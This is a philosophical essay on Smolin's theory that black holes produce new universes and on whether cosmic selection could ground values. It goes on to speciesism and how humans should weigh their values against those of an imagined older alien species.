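The physicist Lee Smolin proposed in 1992 that black holes produce new universes. A black hole can form when the core of a massive star collapses so far that not even light can escape. Smolin (1997), in *Using neutron stars and primordial black holes to test theories*, states the theory as two hypotheses. The first is that the collapse eventually bounces, and a new region of space and time expands on the other side, out of sight of the old one. The second is that the constants of physics, such as the masses of particles, differ at random in the new region, but by too little to have much effect on how many black holes it will make.

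In cosmological natural selection, a universe that makes many black holes has many offspring, and most of them resemble it. After enough generations, small changes to the constants in nearly every universe should either reduce the number of black holes or make no difference. Smolin (2008), in *The status of cosmological natural selection*, claims only that our universe is near a local peak in black hole production. Very different constants might produce far more black holes than ours do.

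Smolin wanted to explain why the constants of physics seem to suit complicated things like stars and living cells. The massive stars that become black holes form in cold clouds of gas. Carbon monoxide cools these clouds, and carbon dust shields them from ultraviolet light, so constants that allow plenty of carbon also lead to plenty of black holes. A rival explanation is that nobody could observe a universe unsuited to observers. In *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, Smolin accepts that carbon and long-lived stars are not independent predictions of his theory, because humans could not exist without them.

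The biologist Andy Gardner and the physicist Joseph Conlon put the theory into the form that biologists use for selection. Gardner and Conlon (2013), in *Cosmological Natural Selection and the Purpose of the Universe*, start from an equation that George Price published in 1970, which applies to anything that has offspring. Let *b* be the number of black holes a universe makes, each of which becomes one new universe, and let *c* be the universe's value for some trait. From one generation to the next,

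change in mean *c* = cov(*b*/mean *b*, *c*) + mean of [(*b*/mean *b*) × Δ*c*]

The first term, a covariance, is the change due to selection. It is positive if universes with more of the trait tend to make more black holes. In the second term, Δ*c* is the average difference between a universe's offspring and the universe itself, so this term is zero if offspring are perfect copies.

Suppose there are 100 universes. Ninety lack the trait (*c* = 0) and make 1 black hole each, and ten have it (*c* = 1) and make 11 each.

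- Mean *b* is (90 × 1 + 10 × 11)/100 = 2, and mean *c* is 0.10.
- The covariance is the mean of (*b*/2) × *c*, minus the product of the two means. This is (10 × 5.5)/100 − 1 × 0.10 = 0.45.
- If offspring are perfect copies, mean *c* rises from 0.10 to 0.55.

Counting the new universes gives the same answer, because 110 of the 200 come from the ten that had the trait. One generation later, the average is 0.93.

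If every birth instead randomizes the constants, each new universe has a 10% chance of having the trait, whatever its parent was like. The second term is then −0.45, which cancels the first. The average stays at 0.10 in every generation because universes do not evolve without inheritance, no matter how many black holes they make.

The equation has no terms for death or competition for food, so it does not matter that universes undergo neither. Gardner and Conlon also prove that this kind of selection acts as if each universe had the purpose of making as many black holes as possible. They do not claim that such selection has had much influence on real universes.

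### Life as a by-product and life with a function

In Smolin's version, life is a by-product of conditions that are good for making black holes. Price's equation does not by itself show that life is a by-product. If all ten of the prolific universes contain life and the other ninety do not, the proportion with life also rises from 0.10 to 0.55, although life made none of the black holes. Elliott Sober illustrated the distinction with a toy that sorts balls through holes of different sizes. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom, but the toy has selected them for their size, just as selection in Smolin's version favours universes for making black holes rather than for containing life.

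Other writers think intelligent beings might make the new universes. The psychologist Michael Price reviews their ideas in ProSocial World's *Could Cosmological Natural Selection Assign a Function to Life?* (2016). The mathematician Louis Crane (1994) and the cosmologist Edward Harrison (1995) each published a version, and James Gardner later wrote two books on the subject. They assume that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could make a universe and would give it the same laws as its own, because otherwise nobody could live there. Harrison suggested that the goal of the evolution of intelligence might be "the creation of universes that foster intelligence". Price compares life in this variant to a reproductive system for the universe, but he calls the idea very speculative and says scientists have no way to test it conclusively.

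If the variant is true, life could have a selected function in the same sense that a heart does. This would require that life in earlier universes made new universes, and that universes with life became common as a result. If nobody anywhere has made a universe yet, life does not have this function, even if humans later make one.

John Smart, who studies the future of technology, sees a moral direction in the process. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (Smart 2021), he suggests that our universe may develop in predictable stages, as an embryo does, and that intelligent life is one of them. He expects advanced civilisations to move into ever smaller and denser places, ending in something like black holes, where they might meet others, pool what they have learned and perhaps make a new universe. He also believes that networks of intelligent beings become more ethical and empathetic the longer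 they survive. He acknowledges that there is little science to prove or disprove such beliefs.

The philosopher Clément Vidal, who founded a research community with Smart in 2008, argues in *The Beginning and the End* that the ultimate good is for evolution in the cosmos to continue without end. Since this universe will probably become uninhabitable, making new ones would be a way to achieve this goal.

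An argument from selection to a universal standard would have to go roughly like this:

1. Universes reproduce, vary and inherit their constants, so selection shapes them.
2. Things that selection shapes have functions. A universe is for making more universes, and life is for whatever it contributes to this.
3. A function sets a standard, as pumping blood does for a heart.
4. This standard does not depend on what any species is like or cares about.
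5. So every agent, of whatever species, ought to help its universe reproduce.

Neither Smart nor Vidal puts it this way, but anyone who wants cosmic selection to justify values, not just explain them, needs something similar.

### Whether universes have evolved

Physicists have not established that black holes produce universes. *Gravitational collapse with torsion and universe in a black hole* (2025) describes a model in which one does, through a series of bounces. Gardner and Conlon mention reasons to doubt that this happens. In one well-studied theoretical setting, a black hole forms and evaporates without any sign of a new universe. A black hole's entropy, which limits how many different states it can be in, also seems too small for the black hole to contain a universe.

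Inheritance is a bigger problem. Gardner and Conlon know of no physical mechanism that would change the constants when a universe is born. They add that if the constants could change, the list of forces and particles probably could too. A universe might then have offspring without electromagnetism, which would resemble it about as little as the shuffled universes in the example resemble their parents. Intelligent makers could copy the constants on purpose, but nobody knows whether making a universe is possible.

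Smolin has nevertheless proposed a way to test his theory with neutron stars. A neutron star, the dense remnant of an exploded star, collapses into a black hole if it is heavier than a certain limit, so a lower limit means more black holes. Hans Bethe and Gerald Brown calculated that the limit would be only about 1.5 times the mass of the Sun if neutron stars contained particles called kaons, which they would if the strange quark were light enough. Making this quark lighter would hardly affect how stars form. Smolin's theory therefore implies that it is already light enough, since otherwise a small change would produce more black holes. Rüdiger Vaas estimates in *Is there a Darwinian Evolution of the Cosmos?* that a universe with the higher limit expected without kaons would make at most a tenth as many black holes.

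In 1997, Smolin wrote that a pulsar of more than 2.5 solar masses would "cleanly refute" the theory. A pulsar is a neutron star whose beam of radiation reaches Earth in regular pulses. He added that anything above 1.5 would trouble someone completely confident in Bethe and Brown's figure. At the time, every well-measured neutron star was below 1.5.

Smolin later gave other limits for the mass of neutron stars. In 2008 he predicted a maximum of about 1.6 solar masses. Brown, Lee and Rho (2008), in *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological Natural Selection*, wrote that a neutron star of about 2 solar masses or more would refute the hypothesis or put it in serious doubt. Astronomers then found a pulsar of 1.97 solar masses. Smolin (2012), in *A perspective on the landscape problem*, replied that newer calculations allowed neutron stars with kaons to reach almost 2 solar masses, so the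 correct prediction was a maximum below 2. He said that reported masses of around 2.4, if confirmed, would be inconsistent with that prediction.

Romani, Beleznay and colleagues (2025), in *PSR J0952-0607*, measured that pulsar's mass as 2.35 ± 0.11 solar masses. If the measurement is right, it contradicts Smolin's later prediction, because it is about three standard errors above the limit of 2 solar masses that he adopted. It is still below the 2.5 solar masses that he set in 1997 as the condition for refuting his theory.

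The measurement could be wrong. The astronomers worked out the pulsar's mass from the light of a very faint companion star, and they left out some velocities that fitted badly. Including them gives a mass of 2.55 but a poor fit. Romani and colleagues also point to another pulsar, whose mass astronomers once estimated at 2.01, partly from visible light. Radio measurements have since lowered that estimate to 1.81. The most reliable method uses the delay that a companion's gravity causes in a pulsar's signal, and the heaviest pulsar they list that was measured this way has a mass of 2.08 ± 0.07. That is clearly too heavy for the prediction of 1.6, but only just over one standard error above 2.

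It is also possible that no neutron star can reach 2.5 solar masses. Tomaswick (2026), in *How Heavy Can a Neutron Star Get?*, reports that researchers in Hungary put the maximum between 2.2 and 2.3. If they are right, astronomers will never find the pulsar that Smolin described in 1997, even though the limit is higher than he predicted. A more recent discovery does not settle the question. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a likely supermassive neutron star in a remarkably wide binary*, estimate that an unseen object orbiting a giant star is about 2.2 solar masses, but they detected no pulses, and the object may be a small black hole.

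Smolin had a legitimate reason to raise his limit, because the calculations for kaons had changed. But each increase made the prediction harder to distinguish from what physicists would expect without his theory. In *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes*, Bramante and Raj (2024) say that the original tests have arguably already falsified the theory. They prefer to reject the tests, because changing one feature at a time is a poor way to measure fitness. When biologists added eggs to kestrels' nests or removed some, the kestrels had fewer grandchildren in both cases. Similarly, a change that gave a universe more black holes might leave it with fewer descendants in the long run. This is a reasonable point about evolution, but accepting it would leave the theory without its clearest test.

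The first premise therefore has little support, though it could still be true. The mass of neutron stars does not affect whether the rest of the argument works.

### A rich world and a lifeless one

Suppose one universe makes a thousand black holes and contains a million inhabited planets, whose people are healthy, free and fond of each other. Another makes a billion black holes and contains no life. If the function of a universe is to make black holes, the second universe is far better.

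Smolin's theory suggests that such pairs would be rare, because most black holes come from stars that need carbon to form. But a universe could also make black holes directly from dense patches of matter soon after its birth. In the simplest models of the early universe, a universe with denser patches is exponentially smaller, so it makes fewer black holes overall. Smolin acknowledges in his 2012 paper that more complicated models allow a universe to be large and still make most of its black holes this way, so it would not need stars or planets.

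Bramante and Raj describe another possibility, in which certain kinds of dark matter collect inside dead stars and turn them into black holes over about a hundred trillion years. More than 75% of the ordinary matter in galaxies would then end up in black holes, compared with about 1% in Smolin's version. Under the proposed standard, the goodness of our universe would then depend mostly on what happens to dead stars long after everyone has died.

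A defender could reply that black holes matter because they lead to new universes, some of which will contain happy people. This is a good reason to want more black holes, but it assumes that happy people are valuable. Anyone who already thinks so can value them without appealing to selection, and would have no reason to want empty offspring universes.

In the variant, only intelligent beings can make new universes, so it avoids the problem of the lifeless universe. But it has a similar problem. It would favour a civilisation of miserable slaves who spend their lives building machines that make universes over a happy civilisation that could build the machines but prefers music. Vidal's standard does not require anyone to be happy either, since evolution could continue forever among bacteria.

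Someone willing to accept these results could still hold the standard, but the comparisons show that it has little in common with what people ordinarily mean by "good". The steps that lead to it are also doubtful.

Step 2 moves too quickly from parts to wholes. A heart is for pumping blood, but it does not follow that the animal is for anything. In Smolin's theory, a universe corresponds to the animal, so its carbon might have a function while the universe had none. Gardner and Conlon's proof does not change this, because biologists use their "as if" as a convenient way to describe the effects of selection, without implying that anyone designed the universe or that it has a goal. The step is more plausible for life in the variant, where life would correspond to an organ.

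Step 3 is true in a weak sense. A universe that makes no black holes might be defective in the way that a kudzu vine with poor roots is, but its inhabitants need not regret the defect, just as a gardener need not regret the vine's poor roots.

Step 4 is also weaker than it looks, because the standard, though stance-independent, would not apply to every possible agent. It would apply to every species in a universe that evolved by selection, but some universes might have begun in another way. In eternal inflation, for example, new universes keep forming in a rapidly expanding space, and the number that form does not depend on the kinds of stars they will contain. Smolin allows that both processes could happen. Agents in a universe with no black holes in its ancestry would then have no function to fulfil. And if some universes reproduced through black holes and others through intelligent life,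 their inhabitants would have different standards, much as turtles and humans do on Foot's view.

### What humans are for, if selection decides

The same reasoning applies to human beings with much better evidence, because we know that animals reproduce and inherit traits. Selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants. If this set a standard for how to live, our proper aim would be to have as many surviving descendants as possible.

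By that standard, a fertility doctor who secretly used his own sperm and fathered ninety children did extremely well, and a woman who adopted three orphans and had no children of her own failed. Hardly anyone believes this, including people who know that their love of children evolved because it helped their ancestors reproduce. If selection among animals does not determine what humans should aim for, selection among universes could do so only if it differs in some relevant way.

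The purposes of universes do not take priority over those of species just because universes are much larger. Selection also happens inside a single body, where it favours tumour cells that divide faster than their neighbours. The patient's survival matters more than the success of those cells, but not because the patient is bigger. Similarly, a whale's interests do not outweigh a person's in proportion to its weight. Selection can favour one thing in cells, another in animals and perhaps another in universes, and nothing in the process ranks these outcomes.

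A defender could say that the universe takes priority because everything else depends on it. Nobody could raise children or write music without a universe. This gives people a reason to preserve their own universe, if they can, but not to make others they will never see.

### Whether the standard gives anyone a reason

Suppose astronomers proved the variant, discovering that life exists because earlier civilisations made universes and that humans could make another by collapsing the Sun into a black hole while people still lived on Earth. Would anyone have a reason to do it?

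The discovery would explain why people exist, but the argument's first three steps contain only facts about reproduction and function, and "ought" first appears in the conclusion. Hume noticed this gap. A supporter could fill it by adding the premise that agents ought to do what selection made them for, but that premise is the claim in dispute, and the case of the fertility doctor is a reason to reject it.

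Real purposes do not settle such questions either. Some parents have had a child partly so that the child could donate bone marrow to a sick brother or sister. A girl born for this reason can later understand exactly what her parents intended and still ask whether she should donate. A good answer would mention that her brother is ill and she can help him. If her parents had wanted her to be a burglar, their intention would give her no reason to steal. Selection has even less authority than the parents, because it does not intend anything.

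People might still have excellent reasons to make a universe. If the Sun were dying and a new universe were the only place their descendants could live, most parents would favour making one. Their reason would be concern for their descendants, and they would have it even if no universe had ever evolved.

Street's argument is also a problem for anyone who feels sure that life has a cosmic mission. In the variant, selection would favour universes whose inhabitants wanted to make more universes, whether or not doing so was good, so the feeling would be no evidence that the mission was worth carrying out. Clarke-Doane's question about the bees also arises here, because someone could know what they ought to do by the standard of universe-making and by human standards, and still have to decide what to do.

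### Values that survive

Smart's belief about networks suggests a broader idea that does not depend on black holes. Perhaps the values that survive in the end will be the right ones, because cruel or foolish values destroy the societies that hold them.

Alexander Zaitsev, an astronomer Smart knew, acted on a similar belief. From 1999, he used a radio telescope to send greetings to nearby stars, without asking permission or consulting many people. Smart reports that Zaitsev thought any civilisation able to receive them would be more advanced than ours and morally better. Smart hopes that a science of networks will one day support this belief, but he thinks the writer David Brin had the most helpful view, which was that there should be international discussion before anyone sent more messages. Brin's proposal seems wise, because a civilisation could survive for a long time by being kind to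 its own members and ruthless to everyone else.

Even if Smart is right about which values survive, their survival does not make them good. He welcomes the future he predicts because he already values ethics and empathy. If the oldest civilisations turned out to be cruel, he could conclude either that cruelty is good or that the universe is worse than he had hoped. The second conclusion is much more plausible.

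The Shakers, a Christian group that grew to several thousand members in nineteenth-century America, believed in pacifism, the equality of the sexes, and celibacy. Only a handful of them remain. Their decline shows that a group with no children has to keep finding converts, not that they were wrong about war or women. Conversely, if one nation exterminated another, the killers' values would survive and their victims' would not, but the extermination would still be wrong.

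Survival does provide some evidence about a rule's effects. A rule that many societies have followed for thousands of years probably has not ruined most of them, so people who want to avoid ruin should be careful about abandoning it. This is useful advice about the means to a goal they already have. But revenge and hostility to outsiders have also lasted a long time, and that is little reason to endorse them.

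### Values that are useful for nearly everything

A standard beyond the human species might also come from what nearly every agent would want as a means to its goals. Whether an agent wants to raise children, sort pebbles or fill the universe with paperclips, more energy and knowledge will usually help. One of Yudkowsky's readers called such things universal instrumental values and proposed that people should therefore value them for their own sake. He thought they would make his morality more objective than a list of things that humans happen to like.

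Yudkowsky replied that no action would appeal to every possible mind. Even if nearly all minds would press a certain button, there could be one that wanted only to leave it alone. His more serious objection was to turning means into ends. A car is useful for buying chocolate and getting to dinner parties, and nearly every agent has some use for travel. On this proposal, people should value travel for its own sake, and might as well drive around with nowhere to go. Yudkowsky suspected that the reader had listed creativity but not driving because creativity appeals to humans, in which case the choice was based on human taste rather than universality.

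Some useful means are seriously wrong. Another reader remarked that killing everyone with different goals would help with a great many goals. This might often be too difficult or dangerous to attempt, but it would be wrong even if it were easy and safe.

Wanting the same means also does not make agents agree about what should happen. If humans and pebblesorters both want the energy from a river, the humans for hospitals and the pebblesorters for moving gravel, each side would prefer the other to have less. Their shared desire for energy gives them something to fight over, and an outsider could not use it to decide who should get the river.

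The proposal's main attraction was its objectivity. How many agents would find something useful is a question of fact, at least once someone has decided which possible agents to count and how much weight to give each. But so is how many people in a town are healthy, and Yudkowsky argued that the first fact seems more important than the second only to someone who already cares about universality. A mind that wanted only paperclips could agree that nearly every agent has a use for energy and still want energy only to make paperclips. The reader who made the proposal later accepted most of this criticism.

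A civilisation that has not decided what it values still has good reason to survive, keep learning and conserve its resources, because these will help with almost anything it later decides to do. Eventually it will have to use those resources for something, and the fact that they are useful for many ends gives it no basis for choosing one.

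## Whether a civilisation should favour human values

Suppose that humans have settled a few nearby stars and meet a species a million years older than their own, whom they call the Elders. The Elders raise all their young together and never learn which are their own. They think that loving one's own child more than other children is a prejudice that leads to inherited wealth, feuds and war. They offer humans a painless treatment that would make them care equally about every child. They also want the unsettled star systems nearby for their favourite activity, polishing moons into perfect spheres. The humans could yield by taking the treatment and giving up the stars, try to trade, or resist.

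A universal standard of goodness might settle who is right about children. If there is no such standard, there is no neutral basis for ranking human values above or below the Elders' values.

### What the lack of a neutral standard leaves open

Giving the two sets of values equal weight is one way of ranking them, and it needs a defence as much as any other. If no judge can compare a chess player with a swimmer, it doesn't follow that they are equally good. It is also unclear what equal weight would mean. If there are 10 billion humans and 10 trillion Elders, equal weight for each species gives human values half of the total, while equal weight for each individual gives them about 0.1%.

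The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, called it a muddle to conclude from the lack of a universal standard that human values don't matter and that humans should stop acting on them. Human activities might be pointless if they failed some test of cosmic significance, but if there is no such test, they cannot fail it. Williams suspected Bertrand Russell of this muddle when Russell wrote gloomily about the tiny Earth and the vast universe. Derek Parfit made the more radical claim that if there are no objective truths about morality, nobody has a reason to do anything. Peter Singer discusses this claim in an interview with Walker, *Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*. Street's theory of reasons is one way to deny it, but even if Parfit was right, nobody would have a reason to stop acting on human values.

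The lack of a neutral standard also doesn't imply that humans may treat the Elders however they like. Saying that humans "may" do something is as much a moral claim as saying that they "ought" to, and the premise is only that no neutral standard exists. If that premise allowed humans to disregard the Elders, it would equally allow one human to disregard another, since it doesn't refer to species.

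The humans therefore have to decide using the values they already have. Many of these concern how to treat others, and Williams and Singer disagree about whether those values should include a preference for humans just because they are human.

### Williams and Singer

Williams thought that people can care especially about humans without believing that humans are important to the universe. Humans are more important *to us*, and everyone in the discussion is human. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can without first asking what those people are like.

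Singer replies that racists and sexists also favour "us", and merely draw the line more narrowly. Singer (1989), in *All Animals Are Equal*, begins with the movements for black liberation and women's liberation, and he wants people to take the same step for other animals. His argument is roughly this:

1. It is wrong to give someone's interests less weight because of their race or sex, because neither affects how much those interests matter.
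2. Species does not affect this either. Pain is just as bad for a creature that isn't human, if it hurts as much.
3. So it is wrong to give someone's interests less weight because of their species.

Singer does not claim that all creatures have equal abilities. Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, quotes his view that equality is a prescription about how to treat others and that a difference in intelligence would not undermine it. She cites Williams among the philosophers who support Singer's view of equality among humans.

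Singer treats killing separately, because some creatures have more to lose. He and Helga Kuhse argue that killing a human is usually worse than killing another animal because humans usually have greater mental powers, such as self-awareness and rationality. They consider the powers each individual actually has, so killing an Elder would be as serious as killing a human adult, and more serious than killing a newborn baby.

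Williams replied that preferring humans works differently from racism. Few racists thought that "he's black" was a sufficient reason on its own, and when they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character. People who favour humans rarely look for a further reason, because "it's a human being" already seems to be one. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, reports the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu's response that racists could have treated race as a basic reason too. Grau answers that Williams was describing how people think. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't help much against Singer, because a racist who gave up the false claims and simply preferred white people would still be wrong. Williams himself admitted that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

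Williams's better reply was to ask why self-awareness and rationality should matter when being human does not. If they matter because people value them, people also value being human. If they matter because the universe is better for containing them, the argument again relies on a cosmic scale of importance. Williams added that even on such a scale, it would be unclear why humans should rank highest, since the variety of insects is one of evolution's most spectacular products.

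Singer can say that suffering is what ultimately matters to him, and that mental powers matter because they affect how a creature can suffer or be happy. Many utilitarians explain this by imagining an observer who knows about everyone's experiences and cares about them impartially. Williams thought that taking on all the world's suffering, even for a few seconds, would be an unbearable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet if they could. Singer and Savulescu object that the observer would also take on all the happiness. Grau defends Williams by saying that no sane and decent person could bear that much suffering, whatever pleasure came with it.

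Singer seems to have the stronger argument. A doctor deciding which of fifty injured people to treat first does not need to feel all their pain, and would probably decide badly if she did. Similarly, we can use the observer to compare interests without trying to share the observer's state of mind. But this only makes impartiality possible. If there is no universal standard, Singer still has to show people that they should care about being impartial, and he can do so only by starting from something they already value. For instance, he could point out that they think a stranger's pain matters whatever the stranger's race.

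Savulescu also argues that species is an arbitrary category. He thinks we would hardly mind if half the people we know turned out to be made of silicon instead of carbon, and concludes that species cannot be what we care about. Grau replies that we would still count them as human, because the ordinary idea of a human being does not depend on chemistry or genes. This reply preserves that idea but makes it less clear who counts as human. If neighbours made of silicon count because we share our lives with them, an Elder who grew up in a human town might come to count too.

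According to *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, Shelly Kagan also argues that people can favour their own species without being prejudiced, though many philosophers find his argument unsatisfactory. Part of the difficulty is that "prejudice" can mean a false belief or an unjustified preference. Williams shows that people can favour humans without holding a false belief about humans' cosmic importance, but this does not establish how strongly people may favour them.

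### Which side are you on?

Williams imagined aliens rather like the Elders. They are kind and reasonable, and long experience has taught them that a species too attached to its own ways causes trouble. So they propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their culture. Williams expected humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the utilitarians among the collaborators. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species. He thought people already rely on this loyalty when they give humans special consideration, but rarely have to spell it out, because no other animal on Earth can appeal to its own species in return.

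Even if humans and aliens agreed on some moral principles, those principles might not settle how the two should live together. In another of Williams's examples, the aliens are benevolent and want to live very close to us, but their faces seethe with what look like worms. The best solution might be to sign a non-aggression pact and live far apart.

Williams then considered a harder case, in which wise aliens conclude that humans will never improve and that this part of the universe would be better without them. People who had given up every preference for humans might have to agree. If they felt reluctant, they could not rule out that this was one more prejudice. Williams thought the only question left to ask them was "Which side are you on?"

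Savulescu believes that people could be justified in resisting even then, because self-interest gives them reasons apart from morality. Self-interest would allow each person to defend his own life, but it explains less well why a childless old man who expects to die before the aliens arrive might care whether humanity survives.

Williams's question is a good reply to anyone who thinks humans need a neutral justification for going on existing, but it is less useful in smaller disputes. If the Elders asked humans to stop keeping hens in cages, loyalty to the species would be a poor reason to refuse, and Williams agreed that critics of speciesism often have a point about how people treat animals. Grau claims only that being human can count morally, and leaves open when and how much.

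The Elders' treatment is a harder case. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) imagines a "psychopathy pill" that would stop people caring about babies. She says that people with a moral sense would refuse it, even if they were offered a reward and would suffer no bad consequences, because they would judge the pill by their current values. The Elders' treatment is not nearly as bad, since every child would still have adults who cared about it. But a mother can reasonably think that her son would lose something if she no longer loved him more than other children, and she doesn't have to judge this by the values she would have afterwards.

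She can learn from the Elders without taking the treatment. If they have good evidence that inherited wealth leads to war, she has a reason of her own to support an inheritance tax.

### Caring about strange minds

The humans might hope that a species as old as the Elders would respect their refusal. Nate Soares, who works on the dangers of advanced AI, argues against relying on such hopes. He would be delighted by a future full of strange minds enjoying themselves in ways he could barely understand, but he thinks this preference is itself a human value, which other minds need not share.

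He illustrates this with a story in which people from Earth meet the drones of an ant queen. The drones politely explain that they would like to kill the humans and lay eggs in their bodies, but the humans are too powerful, so they offer to trade instead. The humans ask whether sentient beings don't naturally respect one another. The drones reply that this is just a fact about humans.

Soares compares wanting vanilla ice cream for oneself with wanting everyone to have a flavour they enjoy. The second wish concerns many more people, but an ant queen has no more reason to share it than the first.

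This seems right, and it is a problem for both sides of the argument about speciesism. Singer's concern for all sentient beings is wider than loyalty to humans, but without a universal standard it is no more neutral. People who want to favour human values cannot assume that this means favouring humans. If concern for strangers is one of those values, acting on human values may require humans to make sacrifices for the Elders.

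In *Human Values Are Contingent*, written for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky try to explain why this concern may be rare. They suggest that our ancestors predicted what others would do by using their own brains as a model. The model was not fully separate from their own feelings, which is why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on his toe. A species that was good at mathematics before it formed large groups might instead have evolved to calculate how closely its members were related to each other, and never have developed a more general kindness.

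They think that culture mattered too. The belief that all people are equal before God helped to end slavery, and they doubt that every possible human history would have led people to value everyone equally. They would be saddened, but not shocked, to find that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders. That figure is a guess, and so is the account of how empathy evolved. Still, the humans in the example have met only one other species, and they would be unwise to risk their children on the chance that it is one of the few that care about outsiders.

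### A future without inherited human values

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, makes a stronger claim about what would happen if human values lost all influence. He argues that the future would then contain almost nothing of worth. He does not mean that it has to look human. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't imagine, but he doubts that such a galaxy would come about unless someone who wanted it had power over the future. The argument is roughly as follows:

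1. Valuable things exist because agents who value them act to create them.
2. Human values have many parts, and losing certain single parts would make a future almost worthless.
3. Most possible minds lack at least one of these parts.
4. So a future under the control of minds that have not inherited human values will very probably be almost worthless.

"Worthless" here means worthless by human standards, and Yudkowsky does not suppose that there are neutral ones.

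Yudkowsky's main example for the second premise is boredom. A mind that shared all our values except the wish not to do the same thing over and over might find the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time. Another mind might care about the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not about whether it had really done so. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so that nobody enjoyed them, though he is unsure whether this is possible.

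These examples are persuasive, but other losses would do less damage. A galaxy of curious and affectionate people with no sense of humour would still contain most of what humans care about. Yudkowsky allows for this, saying that only some losses would be total.

The first premise is too strong. Natural selection has no values, yet on Earth it produced otters that play and parents who love their children, and it may have done the same elsewhere. The third premise may be true of possible minds in general, but the Elders evolved, live together, and care about their young, so they are not a random sample of those minds. Yudkowsky is thinking mainly of artificial minds whose makers failed to give them the right goals, and his argument is much stronger for those.

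The Elders could use the same argument. To them, a galaxy of human families, each putting its own children first, might look like a terrible waste. The argument would then give the Elders as good a reason to want control of the future as it gives the humans.

### Whether other species would have similar values

Sekatskaya suggests that separately evolved species could converge on similar moral norms, just as sharks and dolphins converged on similar shapes because both have to move fast through water. The convergence could start with a limit on killing within the group, which any cooperative species would probably need. Roger Dearnaley (2024), in *Evolution and Ethics*, similarly expects almost all social animals to have some idea of fairness and to get upset when others breach it.

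If these suggestions are right, humans and Elders would understand each other's complaints about cheating. But the Elders may not apply their rules to humans. Sekatskaya expects convergence to lead to good relations only while both sides gain from cooperating, and a species with technology a million years ahead of ours may have little to gain from us.

Convergence is also less likely for values that are not needed for cooperation. Yudkowsky argues that an efficient mind would explore for a while, in case it found something better to do, and then mostly repeat the best thing it had found. The human wish for novelty for its own sake might be an accident of how our brains evolved.

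Tabarrok (2022), in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, shows why it matters how similar alien values are to ours. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the first war, because only the second war would destroy humanity's whole future. Tabarrok replies that if aliens matter morally and would settle the galaxy without us, the future would be about as good either way, so the second war would be only a little worse than the first.

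Suppose humans would rate the future of the nearby stars at 100 if their own descendants lived there. If they would rate the Elders' version at 90, human extinction would mean a loss of 10 units of future value, as well as the lives of everyone it killed. If they would rate it at 1, the future would lose 99 units. Tabarrok has no evidence that aliens would do worse than humans, so he assumes that humans are about average.

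His readers disagreed about this. Arepo argued that if there is some logic behind our values, intelligent aliens should discover it just as they would discover mathematics. Linch expected humans to be more likely than aliens to reach values that Linch would endorse on reflection. If there is no universal standard, Arepo's reason for expecting agreement largely disappears, and any agreement has to come from similar histories. Geoffrey Miller thought that evolution would produce some overlap, but that species which redesign themselves or build AIs could move far from their evolved instincts, which the Elders have had a million years to do.

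Aliens could be unkind to humans and still have a future that humans would value. A species might care only about its own members and give them long, happy and interesting lives. It would be a dangerous neighbour, but humans who were dying out for some other reason could still be glad that it existed. So even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that few species care about outsiders, most of the galaxy might still have value.

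### Defending, competing and attacking

In a later essay, Carlsmith separates two fears about powerful agents with different values. The first is that they might kill people, steal from them or overthrow their governments. The second is that they might respect everyone's rights but use most of the future's resources for something pointless. People often treat these fears as one, but he thinks they justify very different responses.

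He imagines a group of humans whose great passion is making paperclips. They are kind, obey the law, and fill their garages with boxes of them. In a liberal society this is their own business, like collecting stamps or listening to noise music. He then supposes that they work so hard and trade so well that they will soon be more powerful than everyone else combined. They will still respect other people's rights and leave them plenty of space, but they will turn most of the galaxy into paperclips.

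Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he compares it to losing a race to settle empty land, not to suffering an invasion. Humans may use force to defend themselves against an attack, and they may compete for unowned resources with people who have other plans for them. Attacking peaceful people because they have worse hobbies is different from both.

So if the Elders tried to impose their treatment, the humans could resist by force. If the Elders only wanted to polish moons, the humans could hurry to settle some systems first or offer a bargain, but they should not bomb the polishing stations. The answer would change if the Elders were torturing someone. Yudkowsky wrote a story about aliens who eat their conscious, suffering children, and Carlsmith agrees that stopping such things can justify crossing a boundary, but he does not think that stopping a boring use of resources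 can.

Part of his reason is that being nice involves giving some weight to what others want, even when one doesn't share the wish. He limits this, because a sadist's wish to hurt people should not count in favour of letting him do it. But the Elders' wish to polish moons harms nobody, and the humans could help them with little effort.

There are practical reasons too. Suppose two species could settle ten star systems. Five have a habitable planet and few moons, and the other five have many moons but no habitable planet. One species wants habitable planets and the other wants moons. Each values a system of the kind it wants at 10 and one of the other kind at 1.

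- If each takes half of both kinds, each gets 2.5 × 10 + 2.5 × 1 = 27.5.
- If they trade, so that each has the five it prefers, each gets 50.
- If one species takes everything, it gets 55.

Here the difference in values makes the bargain possible. The humans would be foolish to fight, since even if war did them no damage, they would need a better than 91% chance of winning to do as well as they would by trading. But if the Elders are 99% certain to win, they can expect 54.45 from a war, minus the damage they suffer in it. Self-interest will keep them to the bargain only if that damage would exceed 4.45. Carlsmith accepts that many of the practical benefits of tolerance depend on the two sides having roughly comparable power. The humans may therefore have to rely on the Elders also being nice, or make sure that attacking them would do the Elders enough damage to deter a war.

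Carlsmith's view relies on liberal ideas about property and privacy that the Elders may not share, and he does not claim that it is neutral. Even humans disagree about what makes something yours. The Elders might have mapped the ten systems half a million years ago and regard them as theirs. Respect for boundaries is also not enough for a good future. If everyone who cares about love and joy gives way, the future could be peaceful and lawful but bleak. People who care about these things have good reason to bargain hard for a share of the stars, and perhaps to hurry.

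### Evolved and constructed beings

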